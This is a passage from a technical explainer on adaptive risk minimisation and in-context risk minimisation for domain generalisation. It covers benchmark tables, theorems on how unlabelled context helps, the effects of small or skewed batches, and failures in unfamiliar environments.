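| FEMNIST | Worst case | 70.6 | 74.9 |
| Rotated MNIST | Average | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Rotated MNIST | Worst case | 88.8 | 89.3 |

Labels barely changed average accuracy, so for most writers this network could seemingly learn nearly as much from unlabelled characters as from labelled ones. The worst-case gain on FEMNIST suggests that labels help more with unusual handwriting, though that figure depends on a single writer.

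Labels in language-model prompts may also matter less than they seem to. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) cites experiments in which random labels worked almost as well as true ones. It therefore treats in-context learning as a form of domain generalisation, in which the model maps the distribution of unlabelled context inputs to a predictor, as in marginal transfer learning.

### What the theory guarantees

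The theory describes an ideal ICRM, one with the lowest possible expected loss on the training distribution. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, this model outputs the true probability of the label given the input and the context, for any context size.

ICRM without context makes the same predictions as ERM (Proposition 1). The first input in a sequence has no context, so the best available prediction is the labelling rule averaged over the training environments, which is also what ERM learns. The proposition assumes that both methods learn perfectly and sample the environments in the same proportions, and it covers only inputs that could occur in the training environments. In the two-writer example, ICRM would give the first looped shape a 50% chance of being a "2".

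Theorem 1 is about long contexts. Let H(Y | X, C_t) be the average uncertainty about the label Y for someone who knows the input X and the context C_t that precedes it at position t. This is also the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor with that information can reach. The theorem gives

lim_(t→∞) H(Y | X, C_t) = H(Y | X, E),

so with enough context, ICRM predicts as well as a model that knows the environment E. If the environment informs the label, ICRM then has a lower loss than ERM.

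The theorem's main assumption is that the labelling rule for an input depends on a property θ of the environment, and that some function of the input and context converges to θ as the context grows. For the two writers, θ is the writer's type. If the two types use the same shapes with reversed meanings, no such function exists and the theorem does not apply. Like Lemma 9 for marginal transfer learning, the theorem requires the unlabelled inputs to reveal what determines the labels.

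The proof places H(Y | X, C_t) between two bounds. The context cannot be more useful than the environment itself, which gives the lower bound. The context is at least as useful as the estimate of θ computed from it, which gives the upper bound. As the estimate converges, the upper bound falls to the lower one. This proof covers contexts from the training environments, and Theorem 3 deals with new environments.

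According to Theorem 2, even one context input lowers the cross-entropy, and each further input lowers it again. The theorem assumes that inputs differ statistically between environments, and that the input and environment together form the label's *Markov blanket*, meaning that they contain all the available information about the label. It also assumes that the relationships between the variables are described by a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows mark direct dependence. The proof relies on an open path in this diagram from a context input, through the environment, to the label.

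However, an open path allows dependence but does not guarantee it, so the proof must also assume *faithfulness*, which means that variables joined by an open path are dependent. The example with three environments from Müller and colleagues shows why this assumption is needed. It meets the stated conditions, but context is useless because the two environments with different labelling rules have identical input distributions.

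These results describe the best function of an input and its context, so none of them depends on attention. In some problems, ARM-CML could represent that function just as well.

### A stable relation that ERM misses

Gupta and colleagues use a regression example to show how context can reveal a relation that is the same in every environment:

y = αx1 + βμ2 + noise.

Here x1 and x2 are the two inputs, and μ2 is the environment's mean of x2. For example, suppose each environment is a school. A pupil's exam result y depends on how much the pupil studies (x1, relative to the school's average) and on the average past score at the school (μ2), perhaps because strong classmates help. The pupil's own past score, x2, has no further effect.

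A fixed predictor receives x1 and x2 but not μ2. Because pupils with high past scores are more often at schools with high averages, ERM uses x2 as a rough substitute for μ2. But x2 is also related to x1 within each school, and this distorts the coefficient of x1. A linear ERM model estimates it as

α − βδσ12 / (σ1²(σ2² + δ) − σ12²),

where δ is the average of μ2² over schools, σ1² and σ2² are the variances of x1 and x2 within a school, and σ12 is their covariance.

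Suppose α = β = 1, σ1² = 1, σ2² = 2 and σ12 = 1, and that μ2 is 1 in half of the schools and −1 in the rest. Then δ = 1, and ERM's coefficient for x1 is 1 − 1/(3 − 1) = 0.5, half its true value. ERM's coefficient for x2 is also 0.5, although x2 has no effect of its own. The mean squared error is 0.5 above the noise.

A model with a long context can estimate μ2 by averaging x2 over the other pupils. With μ2 as an extra input, linear regression finds the true coefficients, which are 1 for x1, 0 for x2 and 1 for μ2. These are the same at every school, so the model has found a stable relation by adding the kind of information that invariance methods remove.

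The difference can matter more at new schools. If the variance of x1 rises from 1 to 9 and nothing else changes, including the covariance of x1 and x2, ERM's error above the noise rises from 0.5 to 2.5, while the context model's stays at zero. If instead x2 equals μ2 + x1 plus independent noise, the covariance rises with the variance of x1, and ERM's error remains 0.5.

Gupta and colleagues also argue that ICRM can beat ERM here without any context. They consider a model that uses the true coefficients and sets the unknown μ2 to zero. In the school example, this model's error exceeds the noise by 1, which is worse than ERM's unless the variance of x1 exceeds 3. By Proposition 1, an ideal ICRM model without context would match ERM, so it would not predict this way.

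### What an average cannot represent

The regression example shows the value of context but not of attention, because μ2 is itself an average. ARM-CML could learn to compute it.

Gupta and colleagues give a separate example for attention, in which the correct output is the share of context inputs that are larger than the current one. A doctor might use this to see how a patient's test result ranks within a clinic. An attention layer can compare the patient's result with each of the others and add up the answers. Their construction replaces the usual exponential weights with a function that switches from near 0 to near 1. ARM-CML has to encode every other result without access to the patient's. Gupta and colleagues prove that if the encoding is smooth, its average must contain at least as many numbers as the context has inputs to preserve every possible ranking exactly.

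An approximate answer needs much less. An average made up of 100 numbers could record the share of results above each of 100 thresholds, which is enough to estimate any patient's rank fairly precisely. The practical advantage of attention is that nobody has to decide, or train an encoder to decide, which comparisons will be needed later. This advantage should matter more for images, where two characters can be similar in many different ways.

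### ICRM against ARM-CML

The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with 100 context images for the methods that use them. The seven other methods are Tent, two ways of recomputing normalisation statistics, and four ways of training a fixed predictor. ImageNet-R contains art, toys and other renditions of 200 kinds of object.

| Data set | ERM | ARM-CML | Best of seven others | ICRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
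| FEMNIST | 79.3 | 84.6 | 83.3 | 87.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 94.2 | 95.5 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 68.6 | 59.7 | 89.9 | 90.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8 | 31.0 | 35.5 | 39.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 58.9 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 66.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 | 71.0 |

The 2023 preprint has the same figures for ERM, ARM-CML and ICRM on the first four data sets. The final version added the last two, where the results are less favourable. On CIFAR-10-C, Mixup, which trains a fixed predictor on blended pairs of images, has higher average accuracy than ICRM but lower worst-case accuracy (53.9% against 55.9%).

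ICRM's lead of 3.2 points over ARM-CML on FEMNIST is large compared with the standard errors of 0.2 and 0.3. In the worst case, its lead is 11.8 points (70.6% against 58.8%). The lead of 31 points on Camelyon17 is much less informative, because ARM-CML's score there has a standard error of 4.2 and is far below the one Zhong and colleagues reported. A conventional network with recomputed normalisation statistics reached 89.9%, within a point of ICRM.

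### How much of the gain comes from context?

ICRM's lead over ERM is the sum of the difference between the two without context and the change when ICRM receives 100 context images. The last column shows the result when Gupta and colleagues trained ICRM on sequences that mixed environments and then tested it, as before, with 100 images from one environment. All figures are in percentage points.

| Data set | ICRM's lead over ERM | Lead without context | Added by context | Effect of mixed training |
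|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | +8.5 | −0.6 | +9.1 | −6.9 |
| Rotated MNIST | +2.0 | −0.6 | +2.6 | −3.5 |
| Camelyon17 | +22.2 | +23.4 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | +7.4 | +6.5 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| ImageNet-R | +1.6 | −1.5 | +3.1 | −2.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C | +4.9 | +4.5 | +0.4 | −1.6 |

On FEMNIST, ICRM without context is about as accurate as ERM, as Proposition 1 predicts. It does better than ERM only when it receives other characters by the same writer. Mixing writers during training lowers its accuracy from 87.8% to 80.9%, which removes most of its advantage over ERM. This is good evidence that the network learns to adapt to the writer.

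However, context from the right environment may account for slightly less than the full 9.1 points. The network trained on mixed writers also improved with context, from 77.6% to 80.9%, although its training contexts contained no information about the current writer. This is possibly because only the first prediction in each training sequence has no context, so the network is rarely trained to predict without it.

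On Camelyon17, adaptation cannot explain ICRM's gain, because ICRM identifies tumours with 92.0% accuracy when its only image from the new hospital is the one it is classifying. Adding 100 more images slightly lowers accuracy. Training on sequences that mix hospitals works equally well (92.9% without context). Proposition 1 does not rule out this result, since it covers only inputs from the training environments, but it does not explain the result either.

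Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context helps the network find features that ERM ignores. The mixed-training result shows that the context images do not have to come from the same hospital, so they may help just by providing other examples of the same class. This could also explain why mixing made no difference on Tiny ImageNet-C, where images of a given class occur under every corruption.

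Normalisation may also explain some of the difference between ICRM and ERM. For the four data sets other than FEMNIST and Rotated MNIST, Gupta and colleagues started ICRM from a pretrained network and froze its batch normalisation layers. They describe this step only for ICRM. If ERM's layers kept changing during training, that could account for part of the difference on Camelyon17, where recomputing the normalisation statistics alone helps almost as much as ICRM. ERM's accuracy there is also unstable, with a standard error of 7.8 points.

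### Is it the transformer or the separate examples?

ICRM has a transformer that ERM and ARM-CML lack, so some of its lead could come from a larger network. Gupta and colleagues tested this with two more models. ERM+ has ICRM's architecture but no context. ARM+ has the same transformer but receives the averaged summary instead of the separate examples. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with 100 context images for ARM+ and ICRM.

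| Data set | ERM+ | ARM+ | ICRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 77.4 | 83.5 | 87.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 94.3 | 92.8 | 96.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 50.1 | 55.0 | 90.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 29.7 | 5.7 | 39.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 57.0 | 1.5 | 60.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 66.5 | 44.3 | 71.0 |

The transformer does not close the gap on any data set, but several of these comparisons are poor tests. ERM+ is right 50.1% of the time on Camelyon17, about the same as guessing between its two classes, so it learned nothing that worked at the new hospital. ARM+ scores 1.5% on ImageNet-R, although ERM+ reaches 57.0% with the same transformer. The network could ignore an uninformative summary, so that should not do so much harm, and it is more likely that training failed.

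FEMNIST gives the most useful comparison because all three models trained successfully on it. ARM+ is 6.1 points better than ERM+, which shows that a summary of the writer's characters helps. ICRM is 4.3 points better than ARM+, with standard errors of 0.1 and 0.2, so separate examples add substantially to what the average provides.

*METTA* (2026) also tests this choice, but in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. Its agents can use information from earlier episodes of the same task, and the experiment changes only how they combine those episodes. Without any combination, success on one set of unfamiliar tasks stayed around 0.3. Attention and a moving average both improved on this, and attention gave the best overall results across four settings. As on FEMNIST, a simple average provided part of the benefit.

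### What the network attends to

Gupta and colleagues also examined which context images received the most weight. For one handwritten character, the network gave more weight to images with at least two curved arcs and little to a partial circle. For a photograph of a train, it attended to other trains and to a bus. These examples are consistent with the network attending to images relevant to the current one. But they come from individual attention heads on a few sequences, and a large weight does not prove that an image changed the prediction.

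In a broader test, a linear classifier given the network's internal representation of each training image could identify the writer with up to 75% accuracy on FEMNIST and the rotation with 98% accuracy on Rotated MNIST. When the network was trained on mixed sequences, the figures were still 70% and 91%. The mixed network therefore represents much of the same information about the writer, even though it is 6.9 points less accurate. It seems to lack practice in using that information to label other characters.

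### Unlabelled context in newer models

Much recent work on unlabelled context also gives the model some labelled examples. *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs that form two clusters, around the points μ and −μ. Unlabelled inputs can show where the clusters are but not which one has the label +1, so the model needs at least one label.

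They prove that a simplified transformer with a single layer of linear attention cannot use the unlabelled inputs at all. Its best estimate of μ is proportional to

Σ_i y_i x_i,

and the prompt represents missing labels as y = 0, so the unlabelled inputs drop out of the sum. In their experiment, adding about 10,000 unlabelled inputs to 10 labelled ones had no effect. A second layer can use the first estimate to give every unlabelled input a provisional label, then use those labels to improve the estimate. Two layers are therefore enough to benefit. Fan, Rosu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning*, also find that transformers can use many unlabelled inputs alongside a few labelled ones.

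Li and colleagues then apply the idea to TabPFN-v2, a *tabular foundation model* (a pretrained transformer that predicts labels for the rows of a table from labelled rows in its context). They have the model label the unlabelled rows, add these rows to its context with the guessed labels, and repeat. After five rounds, average accuracy on 17 data sets rises from 68.8% to 73.2%, and it improves on 15 of them.

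Much of that gain may be due to class imbalance. The four largest improvements are on data sets where one class is at least three times as common as the other. If the test rows have the same proportions, always predicting the common class would beat the improved model on all four. On the six data sets with nearly equal classes, the average gain is only 1.4 points, and most of it comes from one data set.

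These experiments do not involve new environments, which remain difficult for tabular models. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that every model it tested performed worse under distribution shift. *Context-Constrained Transfer Learning for Tabular Foundation Models via Data Distillation* (2026) states that labelled rows from a different distribution can severely reduce accuracy. A tabular model trained like ICRM, on unlabelled rows from many environments, might learn to adjust for differences between environments, but neither study tests this.

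Language models can even work without true labels. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, first have a model answer each question separately. They then ask each question again, using other questions and the model's earlier answers to them as examples, and repeat this for several rounds. Across 13 language tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy rose from 60.1% to 79.3%, close to the 82.6% it reached with true answers in the prompt.

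This large gain probably did not come from adapting to an environment. Without examples, the model was right 42.9% of the time on a task with two possible answers, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it may not have been doing the task the prompt described. The same procedure raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on school maths problems from 52.2% to 91.4%, slightly above its score with true worked examples. The answer to a maths problem does not depend on the other problems in the prompt, so the examples more likely showed the model how to set out its reasoning and answers.

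The gains were much smaller for GPT-4o, a stronger model that was already good at following instructions. Its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 79.0% on a set of photographs and by 0.8 to 2.2 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions. An experiment could separate adaptation from a better understanding of the task by keeping the instructions and the number of examples fixed, and comparing unlabelled inputs from the same environment with those from other environments.

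## How many context examples are needed, and which ones?

When Gupta and colleagues reran ARM-CML, it classified 83.9% of FEMNIST characters correctly with 25 context images but only 49.5% with none. On Rotated MNIST, the same change lowered its accuracy from 94.2% to 36.5%. ERM, a fixed predictor, scored 79.3% on FEMNIST and 94.2% on Rotated MNIST. An ARM model can therefore be much less accurate than a fixed predictor for a user who has only just started writing.

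### What goes wrong without a context

The table shows average accuracy in per cent for each context size. ARM+ is the version of ARM-CML that uses ICRM's transformer.

| Data set | Method | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | ERM | 79.3 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| | Tent | 78.1 | 77.9 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 83.3 |
| | ARM-CML | 49.5 | 83.9 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 84.6 |
| | ARM+ | 71.4 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
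| | ICRM | 78.7 | 87.2 | 87.4 | 87.5 | 87.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | ERM | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| | Tent | 94.1 | 88.0 | 91.9 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| | ARM-CML | 36.5 | 94.2 | 95.1 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| | ARM+ | 86.9 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 92.8 |
| | ICRM | 93.6 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 96.2 |

Missing information alone would only reduce ARM-CML to about the level of ERM. It falls much further because it never trains without context. In the two-writer example, the summary of 50 characters is close to (0.5, 0) for a type 1 writer and (0, 0.5) for a type 2 writer. A summary of (0, 0) would require 50 gs in a row, which happens about once in 10^15 batches. Training therefore doesn't determine what the network does when it receives (0, 0) because there is no context. It may even misread s1 and s2, which a fixed predictor always gets right.

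ICRM trains at every context size from zero upwards, and without context it stays within 0.6 points of ERM on both data sets. ARM+ has the same transformer but falls 6 to 7 points below ERM+, the version that does not use context, so the transformer alone does not prevent the drop.

ARM-CML did not fail in this way on Camelyon17 or Tiny ImageNet-C, where its accuracy with no context was within 1.5 points of its accuracy with 100 context images. The network had probably not learned to use the context summary on these data sets, which would explain the small difference.

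Most of the benefit comes from the first 25 context images. On FEMNIST, ICRM gains 8.5 points with 25 images and 9.1 with 100. Tent improves more slowly, and on Rotated MNIST it needs about 100 images to match its accuracy without context.

### The first images from a new environment

Accuracy rises fastest over the first 25 images. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving ARM-CML and ARM-BN one image at a time and updating the running average or statistics after each. In the preprint, both methods came close to their full accuracy within 10 images on Rotated MNIST and within 25 on Tiny ImageNet-C, although they had been trained on batches of 50. In a later test on Tiny ImageNet-C, after training on batches of 100, they came close to it within 50 images.

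The context used after release can therefore be smaller than the training batch. But these results measure accuracy after the model has seen that many images, so we can infer little from them about accuracy for a user who only ever writes five characters. A handwriting service could reduce the problem by storing the first few characters and reading them again once it has more context.

### How precisely a small context describes an environment

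A context gives only an estimate of the environment's input distribution. If the inputs are independent and some feature of them has standard deviation σ, the average of K inputs has a standard error of

σ / √K.

With σ = 2, the standard error is 1.0 at K = 4 and 0.2 at K = 100. Halving the error requires four times as many inputs, which is one reason the last 50 images add little.

The precision a model needs depends on how similar the environments are. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 2 in each of two equally common environments, and the model chooses the environment whose mean is closer to the context's average. For normally distributed averages, it chooses wrongly this often:

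| Context size (K) | Standard error | Means 4 apart | Means 1 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 16% | 40% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.3% | 31% |
| 25 | 0.4 | Under 0.001% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.2 | Practically 0% | 0.6% |

When the means are a quarter as far apart, the model needs 16 times as many inputs to reach the same error rate. For an error rate of 2.3%, it needs 64 inputs instead of 4.

Müller and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks to tell two environments apart. They tried 30 distances between the environments' means, three context sizes and three ways of combining the inputs. Environments with closer means were harder to distinguish, larger contexts helped, and how the inputs were combined made little difference.

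Sometimes a single revealing input is enough, and the error then falls much faster than 1/√K. If a share q of inputs is revealing, a context of K inputs contains none of them with probability (1 − q)^K. In the two-writer example q is 1/2, so a few characters suffice. Revealing inputs are rarer in real handwriting. Suppose a model needs another "2" or "a" by the same writer to tell which of the two a looped shape is. If all 62 FEMNIST classes were equally common, a context of 2 characters would include one 6% of the time, a context of 25 would 56% of the time, and a context of 50 would 81% of the time. Average accuracy can therefore level off at 25 images while the model still lacks the context it needs for rare characters.

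### Small batches in practice

Methods that recompute normalisation statistics are especially sensitive to small batches, because they use the estimates in every normalised layer. In the extreme case, where a layer has one activation per image and the batch contains one image, the mean equals that activation, so the normalised value is zero for every image.

In *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening*, Tong, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a method similar to ARM-BN on cell images, drawing each training batch from one laboratory plate. The method achieved 86.0% accuracy on new experiments, compared with 70.3% for ERM. But with only 8 images per test batch, the adaptive methods became much less accurate and their results varied widely, while the fixed models were unaffected.

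In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran Tent on corrupted ImageNet photographs in batches of 1 to 64. A network with batch normalisation performed much worse with batches of fewer than 8 images. Networks with group or layer normalisation, which compute their statistics from each image separately, were less sensitive to batch size. But on the most severe corruptions, adapting the network with group normalisation gave worse results than not adapting it.

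Published tests often avoid this problem by using large batches. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) gives 200 as a common batch size on corrupted CIFAR images and calls reliance on batch size at test time unrealistic. Such reliance is more realistic in a laboratory, where a plate in Tong and colleagues' data has 616 images. Even if the computer can process only 8 images at a time, it can accumulate statistics over the whole plate before making predictions.

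### A context with only one class

ARM training draws each batch at random from an environment, so the batch contains roughly the environment's usual mixture of classes. A column of identical digits written by one user lacks that mixture, and making the column longer does not make it a representative sample of that user's writing.

One channel outputs 1 for s1 and 0 for every other shape. In an ordinary batch from a type 1 writer, half the characters are s1s, so each s1 has a normalised value of +1. If the batch contains only s1s, every activation equals the mean and each normalised value is 0. A g by a type 2 writer also has the value 0, so the channel no longer distinguishes it from an s1.

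Burns and Steinhardt found that batches containing only one class sharply reduced a conventional network's accuracy, to below 50%. Niu and colleagues studied streams with unbalanced classes using SAR, their earlier method for making Tent more stable. They added a memory of one average feature vector per class, so that classes missing from a batch still counted, and penalised features that favoured particular classes. When classes were unbalanced and adaptation continued without a reset, the new version was 21.9 percentage points more accurate than SAR. The network used group normalisation, so avoiding batch normalisation had not been enough to solve the problem.

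Part of that gain may reflect errors that build up as the network keeps changing. ARM-CML and ARM-BN do not change their learned weights, so a skewed batch does not affect later batches if the model adapts to each one separately.

### Inputs that arrive in order

A wildlife camera may take 100 photographs of the same herd within an hour. The training procedure treats inputs as independent draws, but these photographs largely repeat each other. If every pair of inputs has correlation ρ, the standard error of their average is

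σ × √( (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K ).

If a feature measured in K = 100 photographs has standard deviation σ = 2 and correlation ρ = 0.1 between photographs, the standard error of its mean is 0.66, instead of the 0.2 it would be if the photographs were independent. The mean is then only as precise as one from about 9 independent photographs, and even an unlimited number of correlated photographs would only match 10 independent ones. A few photographs from different days and times would represent the camera's surroundings better than a long burst.

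The age of the context examples also matters if the environment changes. Suppose the camera's context contains 1,000 daytime photographs when night falls. After 100 night photographs, an equally weighted average is still 91% daytime. Zhang and colleagues mention, but did not test, an exponential moving average, which gives older inputs steadily less weight. If each new photograph gets a weight of 5%, the average is more than 99% night after 100 photographs. However, such an average is never more precise than an equally weighted average of about 39 independent inputs.

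### Inputs from several environments

*MoETTA* (2025) notes that test-time adaptation usually assumes all test inputs come from one distribution, both within a batch and across batches. It argues that batches from several distributions are more realistic. Such a batch breaks ARM's training assumption that each context comes from a single environment. For example, a context drawn equally from the two types of writer has a summary near (0.25, 0.25), which matches neither type and never occurs in training.

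Niu and colleagues measured how mixing 15 kinds of image corruption affects Tent and test-time training. Networks with batch normalisation were consistently less accurate when adapted to the mixture than when adapted to each corruption separately. Without batch normalisation, some combinations of method and network were about equally accurate either way.

Newer methods recover part of the loss. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) tests batches of 64 images that mix different numbers of corruptions, and reports accuracy 16% above RoTTA and about 5% above DeYO, two earlier adaptation methods. RoTTA uses moving averages of the normalisation statistics, which cannot separate environments that arrive together. If the developer knows the source of each input, they can more simply keep a separate context for each user or camera. An attention-based model such as ICRM could in principle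 learn to give other writers' characters little weight, but its usual training on single-writer sequences does not teach it to.

A few corrupted inputs can change the predictions for all the other inputs in a shared context. For example, changing one activation from 4 to 104 in a batch of 50 raises the batch mean by 2.

### Training with contexts of different sizes

The most direct way to make a model work with short contexts is to include them in training. ICRM does this and performs well both with no context and with 100 images, which is good evidence that the approach works. But ICRM also differs from ARM+ in keeping the context images separate, so comparing the two is not a controlled test.

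ARM-CML could use the same idea with little extra computation. Its context network already encodes every image in the batch, so each image's context could be a running average over the images before it. One batch of 50 would then cover every context size from 0 to 49 without more predictions. The model would also need a learned default summary for the first image, and perhaps the value of K as an extra input.

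Zhang and colleagues suggest another default, the running average of the summaries seen in training. Without further training, this could fail too, because the average for the two types of writer is again about (0.25, 0.25), a summary the prediction network has never received.

### Blending with training statistics

Schneider and colleagues' method treats the training statistics as M extra images, which makes a small batch less noisy but pulls the estimate towards the training mean. Let δ be the distance between the new environment's true mean and the training mean. The expected squared error of the blended mean is

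(M/(M + K))² × δ² + (K/(M + K))² × σ²/K.

The first term is the error from relying on training data, and the second is the sampling error in the test batch. Their sum is smallest when M = σ²/δ², whatever the context size.

Suppose σ = 2, K = 4 and M = 16. If the new mean is only 0.5 from the training mean, blending reduces the typical error from 1.0 to 0.45. If it is 4 away, blending raises the error from 1.0 to 3.2. So blending helps most in environments that need little adaptation. A developer with many training environments can measure how far their means usually lie from the overall mean and choose M accordingly, although a very unusual environment would still need a smaller M.

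MixNorm, a method described in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, blends the current image's own statistics with a moving average from earlier test images:

μ_mixed = λ × μ_local + (1 − λ) × μ_(t−1).

Averaging over earlier images works for a batch of one and does not pull the estimate towards the training data, but it is useful only if those images came from a similar environment.

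With enough images, adapting the statistics is often worth the risk. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) examines methods in which one copy of the network, the teacher, guides the adaptation of another. With batches of 64 images, updating the teacher's statistics gave better overall results than keeping them at their training values.

### Falling back on a fixed model

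A service can also use a fixed predictor until it has enough context. With the models Gupta and colleagues tested, it would use ERM for a new writer's first characters and switch to ARM-CML at some point before the 25th. This avoids the failure at zero context but requires the developer to train and maintain two models.

One network can sometimes work with either fixed statistics or those of the test plate. Tong and colleagues trained such a network while shifting each batch's means and standard deviations in the direction that most harmed its predictions. On the full RxRx1 data, it was right 74.6% of the time with fixed statistics and 87.0% with the plate's, so falling back on fixed statistics lowered accuracy by 12.4 points but still beat ERM. On the WILDS version, which has three image channels instead of six, fixed statistics were slightly better (39.6% against 39.3%), and both were far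 above ERM's 28.7%.

Gradient-based methods need a different trigger, because the network can deteriorate even when it has plenty of images. SAR restores the original parameters when the average entropy of its predictions becomes abnormally low, which is a sign of collapse. It did so only three times in all of Niu and colleagues' SAR experiments.

Müller and colleagues switch to a fixed model when a context looks unfamiliar, but in one of their tests they used sets of 1,024 inputs to detect this, which would not work for a writer who has supplied only five characters. For short contexts, the developer can decide in advance how many inputs to require before using the adaptive model. To do this, they can take labelled environments held out from training, cut their contexts to 1, 2, 5 or 10 inputs, and find the size at which the adaptive model starts to outperform the fixed one. If inputs will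 arrive consecutively after release, the shortened contexts should include runs of consecutive inputs as well as random samples.

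## What happens when the test environment is unlike the training ones?

The theory behind ARM covers a new environment only if it comes from the same distribution as the training environments. Zhang and colleagues state this condition when they introduce their objective, and Lemma 9, which they use to justify the objective, has the same limit. Under the lemma, the best adaptive model can still fail in a set of environments with total probability zero, which could include any kind of environment that the training population does not contain.

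A new writer usually meets the condition. Nobody in the training data has quite the same handwriting, but the new writer and the training writers can come from the same population. If all the training writers were adults, a six-year-old learning to write would be a new kind of environment. ARM also helped with types of image corruption that were absent from training, so the condition is not necessary, but without it there is no general reason to expect ARM to work.

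### Why more context may not help

Suppose two new types of writer join the two in the running example.

| | Writes "2" as | Writes "a" as | Input distribution p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (training) | g | s1 | half g, half s1 |
| Type 2 (training) | s2 | g | half g, half s2 |
| Type 3 (new) | s3 | g | half g, half s3 |
| Type 4 (new) | s1 | g | half g, half s1 |

With a type 3 writer, the context correctly shows that half the characters are s3s. But no training writer used s3, so the model has never learned what its presence implies about g. A context of 1,000 characters gives a more precise estimate of the share of s3s than a context of 10, but no more information about what they imply. If s3 happens to look like s2, the network may treat the two alike and get everything right. Similar chance resemblances may explain some of the success on unfamiliar corruptions.

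A type 4 writer is worse, because the inputs look exactly like those of type 1. The model reads every s1 as "a", which is wrong, and takes an s1 in the context as evidence that g means "2", which is also wrong. It gets a character right only if that character is a g, the K others are all gs, and its guess is lucky, so

error = 1 − 2^-(K+2).

The error is 75% with no context, 87.5% with one character and 99.2% with five. For a type 1 writer, the same five characters would have reduced the error from 25% to 0.8%. Context can therefore make an adaptive model wrong more often when a clue means something different in the new environment than it did in training.

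### What theory can promise without the assumption

One approach is to let the guarantee weaken with distance. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, prove a bound of this kind for any model with fixed parameters:

loss in the new environment ≤ average loss in a mixture of training environments + L × W.

W is the Wasserstein distance between the new environment and the mixture, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. L limits how fast the loss can change with distance. If the average loss is 0.05, L is 1 and W is 0.1, the loss in the new environment is at most 0.15. The bound holds for any mixture weights, so one can choose the weights that make it tightest.

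A developer can't calculate this limit from unlabelled inputs, because the distance has to take labels into account. Types 1 and 4 have identical inputs, so a distance that ignored labels would be zero between them, even though a model can be perfect for one and always wrong for the other.

The bound applies to an adaptive model once the context is fixed, because that makes the model an ordinary fixed predictor. But the bound's first term is then the model's loss on training examples when it classifies them using the *new* environment's context. This loss may be far higher than the loss the model reached in training.

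*Rural Readiness* assumes nothing about how the new environment relates to the old ones, and allows an adversary to choose them all. Dwork and colleagues motivate this with rural patients, who may differ from the patients of the large research hospitals where diagnostic models are usually trained. They begin by explaining that low error cannot be guaranteed in every new environment, because if all the training populations are identical and the new one is very different, the training data give little reason to expect low error there.

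The goal is therefore relative. In the new environment, the learner must do about as well as the worst predictor, within some class, whose error is below a threshold in all the training environments. This is a strong guarantee if the training environments are varied enough to eliminate every predictor that would fail in the new one, but otherwise it guarantees almost nothing.

Their theorems concern fixed predictors, but the same reasoning applies to the writers. Many adaptive rules make no errors on types 1 and 2 once the context is long enough. Some of these rules label s3 as "2" and others as "a", and they also differ in how they label g beside an s3. The training data cannot distinguish between them, and the worst one mislabels every type 3 character. To rule it out, the developer needs writers who use s3 in the training data, or an assumption about how such writers behave.

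### Distant environments with a familiar structure

Gupta and colleagues make an assumption of the second kind in Theorem 3 of their ICRM paper. There are two classes, and in each environment the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Each environment is described by a list of numbers, γ, which gives the proportion, mean and covariance of class 0, then those of class 1.

A long enough unlabelled context reveals the two clusters but not which class each belongs to. The true description, γ, and a list δ in which the classes are swapped therefore fit the context equally well. The learner has to choose between them by comparing them with the training environments.

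The theorem uses *Voronoi cells* to state when this works. The Voronoi cell of a point in a set is the region closer to it than to any other point in the set, like the area for which one post office is the nearest. Here the points are the γ and the swapped δ of every training environment. According to Theorem 3, there is an in-context learner that makes Bayes optimal predictions in every new environment whose γ falls in the cell of a training γ.

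A learner can achieve this by working out both possible descriptions from the context, keeping the one closer to a training environment, and using it to calculate the more probable class for each input. Swapping the classes in any two descriptions leaves the distance between them unchanged. So if the true description is closer to a training γ than to any δ, the swapped description is further from every training γ than the true one is from its nearest, and the learner keeps the true one.

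For example, suppose each input is a single number, the two classes are equally common, and each class has a standard deviation of 1. Classes 0 and 1 have means of 0 and 4 in one training environment, and 1 and 5 in the other. In a new environment, the means are 10 and 14. The correct description of the new environment, (10, 14), is 12.7 from the nearest training environment, while the swapped one, (14, 10), is 13.9 away. The learner therefore chooses the correct description, places its threshold at 12 and is wrong 2.3% of the time, which is the Bayes risk. A fixed predictor with a threshold of 2.5 would assign practically every input to class 1 and be wrong half the time.

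With these clusters, the training cells include every environment in which class 1 has the higher mean, as it does in training, so being far from the training environments does no harm by itself. If class 1 has the lower mean, the learner picks the swapped description and is wrong 97.7% of the time.

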